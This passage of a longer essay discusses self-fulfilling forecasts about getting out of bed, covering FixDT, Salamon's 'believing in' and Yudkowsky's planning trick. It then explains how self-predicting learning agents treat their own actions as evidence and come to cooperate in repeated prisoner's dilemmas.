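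The advice to choose a productive belief works only for certain curves. If she gets up one morning in ten whatever she expects, 0.1 is her only accurate forecast and confidence doesn't help her. Confidence can also make her less likely to get up. Suppose she has a train to catch and gets up with probability 0.9 − 0.6*p*, because she dozes when she feels sure of being on time. Her one accurate forecast is then about 0.56, and being certain she will get up would reduce her chance to 0.3. In *Steam*, Demski (2022) mentions an extreme version called the procrastination paradox, in which someone who is sure she will do a task can always put it off, and so may never do it.

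### Choosing the best accurate forecast

When several forecasts would come true, one could pick the best. *FixDT* (Demski 2023) turns this into a decision theory. The name is short for "fixed-point decision theory", and Demski credits the ideas largely to Scott Garrabrant and others. The agent starts with a function like f, which gives what would happen for each forecast she might hold, and she must adopt the fixed point of this function with the highest expected value. If getting up is worth 10 to the woman and staying in bed is worth 0, the three forecasts are worth 0, 5 and 10, so she forecasts 1 and gets up.

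This works only if there is a fixed point, a forecast that matches the agent's actual chance of getting up when he believes it. A contrary teenager who gets up if he thinks it less than 50 per cent likely, and stays in bed otherwise, has no such forecast. Demski excludes these cases by requiring the chance of getting up to be a continuous function of the forecast, so it may fall very steeply around 50 per cent but cannot jump.

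FixDT makes no basic distinction between acting and forecasting. Demski imagines a robot whose motor turns on when the robot believes strongly enough that the motor will turn on. He describes his own typing in the same way, with his fingers reacting to what he expects them to type. An FDT agent deciding whether to get out of bed would reach the same answer as a FixDT agent, provided that her reasoning outputs the forecast and her body responds to it.

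Antill (2016) defends choosing like this in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*. He observes that someone who knows a belief would fulfil itself has no evidence for holding it rather than its opposite, since she would be right either way. He argues that she ought to believe whatever would be best if true. She should consider what is good about getting up, not how useful it would be to believe she will, which he thinks is never a good reason for belief. She can do this because, when the matter is up to her, deciding what is to be true is a proper way of settling what is true. This lets her join two questions that Hieronymi separates, whether she will act and whether to act.

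The argument assumes that she knows her belief would fulfil itself, and Demski himself doubts that an agent could learn this. She never observes her chance of getting up, only whether she got up under the forecast she held that morning. Suppose she has always forecast 0 and always stayed in bed, and she is considering two hypotheses. On the first, her chance of getting up follows the curve f. On the second, it is always half her forecast, so any forecast above 0 is too high. Both imply that she will stay in bed if she forecasts 0, so she cannot learn which is right while she keeps forecasting 0.

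Even a little weight on the gloomy hypothesis matters. If she gives it a weight of *w* and gives the curve the rest, she has a fixed point above 0 only if

(1 − *w*)(1 − 5*w*) ≥ 0, that is, when *w* ≤ 0.2.

At a weight of 0.1, she can still consistently forecast 0.94. At any weight above 0.2, the only forecast consistent with her beliefs is 0, so under FixDT she expects to stay in bed. She then stays in bed and learns nothing that would change her mind. She is in a similar position to the program that takes the $5, although she has made no mistake in logic.

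Demski is more hopeful that an agent can learn stable fixed points if it gets close to them. If the agent forecasts a 0.9 chance of getting up, she gets up on 97 per cent of mornings, which favours the hypotheses that were pulling her forecast upwards. Near an unstable point, the results move her forecast away from it. One reader sketched how an agent with two switches, only one of which responds to its expectations, could learn from its record which one it controls. The reader also asked what was so bad about settling for stable fixed points. Demski worries that the stable ones may be terrible and the unstable ones wonderful.

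He considers correcting for this by biasing forecasts towards success. In his example, a news network finds that bank runs keep exceeding its forecasts by about 5 per cent, which pushes its honest forecasts upwards. Its executives tell reporters to lower the figures by 10 per cent. But the figures are no longer honest probabilities, and viewers who notice the policy can add the 10 per cent back. A woman who always tells herself that she is sure to get up has the same problem if the part of her that wants to sleep has learned to discount what she tells herself.

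*Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (2026) builds on FixDT, but objects that comparing all the fixed points and choosing the best brings back the five-and-ten problem. It proposes instead that the agent's desires pull gently on her beliefs. Suppose a runner has a 36 per cent chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4 per cent chance if she doesn't, and she expects to train with probability 0.25. Her overall chance of winning is then 12 per cent. Her desire to win pulls up her belief that she will win. This mainly raises her belief that she will train, because evidence supports the 36 and 4 per cent figures but doesn't yet settle whether she will train. She then trains, if expecting to train is enough to make her do it.

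The writer admits that such an agent may get stuck in a poor equilibrium. For example, if the woman in bed starts with a forecast of 0 and something adds 0.05 to it at every round, her forecast settles at about 0.06. The addition has to exceed 0.096 to carry her forecast past the middle of the curve, after which it rises to certainty.

### Investing in a morning

Anna Salamon, whose account of willpower as money informed the planner's bargain, thinks people can get the benefit of confidence without changing their forecasts. In *Believing In*, Salamon (2024) recalls asking volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote answers such as "kindness" and "the environment". At first she thought they were confused, but she later decided they were using a second, equally respectable kind of belief. Predictions are like bets on outcomes that the belief does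 not affect. Believing in something is more like backing a Kickstarter project, because people put resources into it expecting it to repay them.

Her main example is writing a difficult email. She decides to believe in finishing it in three hours, although she predicts it will take longer, since something usually goes wrong. The target helps her make many small choices consistently, such as how long to search for a word or whether to rewrite a paragraph. Without it, she might spend several minutes on an unimportant sentence and then rush the important ones. She can miss the target without having predicted wrongly. She needed practice to keep the target separate from her prediction, including about 20 hours of difficult games in which she tried to play fully for a win she did not expect.

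The woman in bed could believe in getting up at seven while forecasting only a 60 per cent chance that she will. She might lay out her clothes, grind the coffee and tell a friend about the plan. Salamon thinks such commitments should often be public, because other people can then contribute to them. She knows a leader could abuse this, and proposes a test for deception. An honest appeal should still persuade people who can see exactly how the speaker came to make it.

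Demski's *Steam*, which grew out of a discussion with Sahil Kulshrestha, is an earlier and looser version of a similar account. An idea gains steam as someone moves from toying with it to making plans and then acting. On the simplest reading, steam is the person's probability that she will act, so each biscuit she refuses adds some. On another, it is a limited supply of attention, which would help with the procrastination paradox because nobody could count on having enough of it later. Demski also describes an agent that is good at puzzles and knows it, but doesn't know that it knows. It seldom starts a puzzle because it expects its later self to give up. He suggests that willpower may be mostly this kind of trust in one's later self, and calls his account very informal.

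Salamon's view is easier to act on than Demski's because the woman doesn't have to find out how her forecasts affect her. She still has to predict that the investment will be worthwhile, and she can be wrong. If she lays out her clothes every evening for a month and never puts them on by seven, she should stop believing in it, at least in that form.

### Changing the plan

Yudkowsky (2025) describes a trick for getting out of bed that sounds much like a self-fulfilling forecast. It appears in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, an essay about how he stays calm while expecting the end of the world. When he cannot get up, he turns his attention to the part of his mind that holds his next movement, puts in an image of himself getting out of bed in a few moments, and lets the image run. He rarely does this because it is a roundabout way of getting up.

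Yudkowsky denies that the image is a prediction, though it feels like one. He thinks the brain reuses some of its predictive machinery to control movement. Its output depends partly on past experience, but its job is to make the body move, so he regards himself as free to change it as he would any plan. He does not raise his estimate of how likely he is to get up, and he insists on keeping questions of fact separate from the benefits of believing one answer. *Little Echo* (2025) quotes his advice: "If you need a good thing to happen, use a plan for that."

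He is particularly scornful of people who meditate on Löb's theorem until they are convinced that whatever they believe comes true. He concedes that this can work for them, because someone who expects it to work may thereby overwrite the image that controls her movements. But he thinks she could have changed that image directly, without deceiving herself.

Yudkowsky also denies that prediction and planning are the same thing at a deeper level. The chess computer Deep Blue kept them entirely apart and played very well. One of his readers partly disagreed, arguing that someone writing an essay has to decide whether to include an idea and whom to address, and that each decision requires a forecast of the other. A mind that builds a large plan piece by piece may therefore have to treat the same future act sometimes as a choice and sometimes as a fact, and this would not be unique to human brains.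 The reader's argument shows that planning requires self-prediction, but it doesn't show that one should change the plan by changing the prediction.

### Where they disagree and what would test it

Salamon and Yudkowsky disagree less than their language suggests. Both want the woman to forecast honestly and to put her effort into something other than the forecast. Salamon's project can last for months and involve other people, while Yudkowsky's image lasts a few seconds, but his advice to use a plan would apply equally well to her email. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether such a commitment should be called a kind of belief.

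Yudkowsky's disagreement with FixDT is more substantial. He objects that a follower of FixDT lets the value of getting up influence what she believes. She can answer that she isn't deceiving herself, because she considers only forecasts that will be accurate once she holds them. This is a good answer if she knows her curve. If she is wrong about it, and gets up one morning in ten whatever she thinks, a forecast of 1 will be false nine times in ten. She may also have promised a colleague an early meeting because of it. If she had only planned to get up, the plan would have failed just as often, but she would have known not to promise the meeting.

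They also make different factual claims about what her body responds to. In the simple model of the bedroom, it responds to her forecast. On Yudkowsky's account, it responds to the image of her next movement, and a forecast matters only if it changes that image. On Salamon's account, much depends on what she has already invested in the morning.

The gym studies are evidence against the idea that confidently expecting to do something generally makes people do it, since members went far less often than they expected. But they made those forecasts up to four weeks ahead, and a forecast might have more influence over a movement that is seconds away. Readers' reports about Yudkowsky's trick are mostly inconclusive. One reader tried it and stopped having trouble getting up, although he thought he had failed to perform the trick. Another, who uses a similar method and calls it visualisation, finds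 that it works only when she already intends to act, so her intention may explain most of the effect.

An experiment could separate the effect of forecasting that you will get up from the effect of picturing it. Researchers would record when volunteers got up, and on some evenings give them accurate information that raised or lowered their forecasts, without mentioning plans. On other mornings, they would ask the volunteers to picture getting up as the alarm rang, after explaining that this might well do nothing. If picturing it got people up while their forecasts stayed the same, the simple forecasting model would be missing something important. If changing the forecasts didn't affect when people got up, even for those near the middle of the scale, there would be little reason to choose among forecasts.

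If volunteers behaved differently after the forecast changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because Yudkowsky could reply that the new forecast had changed what they pictured. The researchers would then need to ask volunteers what they had pictured, and few people may be able to tell. They would also need a control group that was never asked for a forecast, since the question alone can change what people do.

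## Learning agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes artificial agents that learn from a record of their past how their predictions affect them. These agents use a single set of beliefs to predict both their own next action and what they will observe next. The theory concerns separate agents that deal with one another, such as AI systems built from the same model. It shows how an agent could come to treat its own choice as evidence about another's, even if nobody has told it that the two are alike.

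### From free actions to predicted ones

The older model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. An AIXI agent repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, initially giving simpler programs more weight. It then shifts weight towards the programs that best predict what it observes, and follows the plan with the highest expected reward. Its hypotheses cover how the world would respond to each action but not which action the agent will take, so it learns nothing from acting until the world responds.

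*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al.) introduced Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own behaviour. It looks one step ahead and relies on a forecast of what it would do after that. But its actions change only its beliefs about itself, and its observations change only its beliefs about the environment. Because it keeps these beliefs separate, what it learns about itself tells it nothing about other agents.

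Meulemans and colleagues combine the two sets of beliefs. Each hypothesis is now a whole universe, which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations. When the agent takes an action *a*, the weight of each universe changes:

new weight = old weight × (probability of *a* in that universe) / (average probability of *a* across all universes)

The agent updates the weights again when it sees what happens next.

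### How an act becomes evidence

In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent thinks two universes are equally likely. Each player independently cooperates with probability 0.9 in one universe and 0.1 in the other.

Before acting, the agent thinks the other player has an even chance of cooperating. If the agent cooperates, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the other player's chance of cooperating becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If the agent defects, that chance becomes 0.18.

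Cooperating: 0.82 × 2 = 1.64

Defecting: 0.18 × 3 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.36

The agent cooperates. An AIXI-style agent would put the other player's chance of cooperating at 0.5 whatever it did itself, so it would value defecting at 2 and cooperating at 1. Neither player influences the other in either universe. The agent's action is evidence about the other player's only because the agent does not know which universe it is in.

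This kind of evidence can disappear quickly. Suppose both players cooperate and then play again with the same dispositions. The agent is now nearly certain that it is in the first universe, and even if it defected, it would still put the other player's chance of cooperating at 0.82. Defecting is therefore worth 2.64 and cooperating only 1.80. The agent has learned its own disposition, so it learns little from its next act, just as the man outside the pizza shop learned little from giving in once he had felt his craving.

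### Copies that do not know they are copies

Cooperation lasts in the paper's main example because each agent thinks the other might be an exact copy of itself. The two agents are identical and play many rounds, but each cares only about the current round, so fear of retaliation gives neither a reason to cooperate. Each initially assigns probability α to the other having the same strategy, and probability 1 − α to the other's strategy being drawn independently from the same pool.

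If the other player is a copy, the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If the other player is not a copy, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, whatever the other player does. The agent therefore cooperates when it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

Suppose α is 0.1, and each of the first four rounds of mutual defection rules out half of the remaining strategies by weight.

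| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Share of the pool not yet ruled out | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.64 | Cooperate |

Two unrelated strategies would probably have differed by the fifth round, so even mutual defection is evidence that the players are copies. They cooperate from then on. But if a fifth of the pool always defected against a defector, the probability of a copy would never exceed 0.36, and both agents would defect forever. In general, if *m* is the share of the pool that would keep defecting, the agents eventually cooperate only if

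α > *m* / (1 + *m*)

The outcome therefore depends on the agents' initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large because a universe with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents. They prove that a prior favouring short programs always connects an agent's policy to its environment to some degree, and that the connection can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs. The proof does not determine how strong the connection should be for any particular pair of agents.

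### What the agents must include among their hypotheses

The main results require two conditions. The first, a "grain of truth", is that the agent gives some weight to the true universe, including itself. The two-universe example fails this condition because neither universe contains a player that does the agent's calculation. The second, a "grain of uncertainty", is that the agent gives every possible history a nonzero probability, so that it doesn't divide by zero when it conditions on an act it does not expect to perform.

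The grain of truth condition is hard to satisfy. The agent's policy depends on which universes it considers, so adding a universe that contains its actual policy can change that policy. If two agents are modelling each other, correcting one agent's list of universes can make the other's out of date. AIXI agents fail the condition when they interact with each other, because none of the programs they consider can run AIXI.

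Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a fixed point. They prove that an oracle, an idealised device for answering questions, can report the predictions of a mixture of programs even when those programs consult the oracle themselves. No real computer could run the resulting agents. The agents must also all use the same oracle, which gives them a consistency that separately built agents would lack.

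### Where the agents end up

A group of agents is in a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent's policy is the best one by its own beliefs, counting its actions as evidence, and its predictions match the true probabilities of what happens. The main theorem covers repeated games in which every agent sees every move and knows its own payoffs. If the agents satisfy both grain conditions, then for any ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, they are in such an equilibrium, except that their predictions may be off by up to ε.

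The paper also defines a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents share one account of how their policies depend on one another. If they all start with the same beliefs, their behaviour comes arbitrarily close to an approximate embedded equilibrium. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy while the others kept theirs.

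Accurate predictions do not guarantee good results, because they need only be accurate about what actually happens. If the agents also have to learn what rewards they will get, any set of deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that departing from its routine would show that it lives in a terrible universe. It then never departs from the routine, so it never discovers its mistake. Similarly, Dean works late because he expects to waste an early night, so he never finds out whether he would.

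Self-prediction can also keep an agent from carrying out a long plan. Catt and colleagues conjectured that, in all but exotic cases, an agent that looks one step ahead and predicts its own later actions would end up planning as well as AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this for agents that look any fixed number of steps ahead. In their counterexample, the agent expects to return to its usual action after a few departures and never settles on the best long-term plan. Demski's puzzle-solver, which seldom starts because it expects to give up, has much the same problem.

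### An experiment with learning agents

The 2025 paper is theoretical, but some of the same researchers later tested learning agents in experiments. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies that responded only to the previous round. One type of learner used a model that jointly predicted actions, observations and rewards.

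The learners came to cooperate with one another, but they ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner or knew from the start of each game who their opponent was.

Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to extortion. A learner that faces many kinds of opponent has to adapt during the game, which makes it exploitable. When they trained a new network against such a learner, the network forced the learner to cooperate on unfair terms. When two of these extorters played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

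A standard type of learner without the joint predictive model also came to cooperate, so cooperation did not require joint prediction. The experiment therefore does not show that agents cooperate because they treat their own choices as evidence. If the learners had cooperated because they were alike, telling a learner that it faced another learner should, if anything, have increased cooperation.

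### Learned correlation and subjunctive dependence

Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as followers of EDT because the agents judge an action by conditioning on it. They set FDT aside because they consider it hard to formalise in their setting and unlike the way current AI models make predictions. Their agents are uncertain which algorithm they run and treat each action as evidence about it, rather than considering what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave a different output.

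When facing a possible copy, a follower of FDT gains 1 by cooperating if the other player runs the same decision procedure, and loses 1 if the other player chooses independently. It therefore cooperates when the probability of a match is above one half, as the self-predicting agent does. The self-predicting agent can estimate this probability from past moves, whereas FDT needs a model of which things depend on which others.

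However, the copies cannot learn the whole map from past moves. Once they cooperate in every round, they never see what would happen if one of them defected, so their expectations about that case come from the beliefs they started with. In the stricter embedded equilibrium, those expectations come from a distribution that someone outside the game has to provide, which serves much the same purpose as FDT's map.

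The approaches differ on Parfit's hitchhiker. Once a self-predicting agent reaches the city, it has ruled out every universe in which the driver left it in the desert. Like other EDT agents, it then keeps the $1,000 unless paying would be good enough news about future rides.

In an online discussion with the same title as the paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a commenter called the theory "updateful" to distinguish it from updateless choice. An agent that follows FDT still pays after learning that it is safe, because learning this does not end the subjunctive dependence.

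Another commenter asked whether the framework leads separate CDT agents to cooperate. In one of the paper's examples, agents that treat their own actions as free learn to cooperate, but they do so because they wrongly believe that their moves cause the other player to make the same ones.

### Parts of one mind

Meulemans and colleagues write about separate agents, so applying their results to parts of one mind is an inference. The parts would need to share enough structure, but they would not have to be full copies. One theorem concerns programs that differ overall but share a subroutine. If someone could identify the subroutine from each program's behaviour, a prior that favours simplicity can make the connection between the programs as strong as one likes. The planner and the restless part might share a subroutine for reasoning about whether to honour a deal. They could also want different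 things, since the main theorem lets each player have its own payoffs.

The parts would also have to learn about each other from a common record. A woman's memory of her working evenings might serve as that record, if both parts can draw on all of it. If each part remembers only what matters to it, the main theorem does not apply. The closest match is then a weaker result for agents with private observations.

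The record must also include anything else that affects both parts. Suppose that each evening the planner and the restless part choose at the same time whether to give way to the other, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above. Each independently gives way with probability 0.9 after a good night's sleep and 0.1 after a bad one. Good and bad nights are equally common.

The numbers are the same as in the two-universe example. If the record omits sleep, the planner sees that the restless part gives way 82 per cent of the time when the planner does, so the planner gives way. Repeating the choice does not weaken this evidence, because each night's sleep is different. But if the planner knows how the woman slept, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the restless part, and it holds out. An FDT agent that knew sleep was the only connection between the two parts' choices would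 hold out even without knowing how she had slept. If the choices still matched on evenings with the same sleep, mood and workload, shared reasoning would be a more plausible explanation.

Even parts that shared their reasoning could not make every bargain this way. In the bargain over a free Sunday, the planner gets its working evening first and has to keep its promise afterward, like the hitchhiker. If it reasons like a self-predicting agent, it breaks the promise and does the chores on Sunday, unless it treats this Sunday as evidence about later ones.
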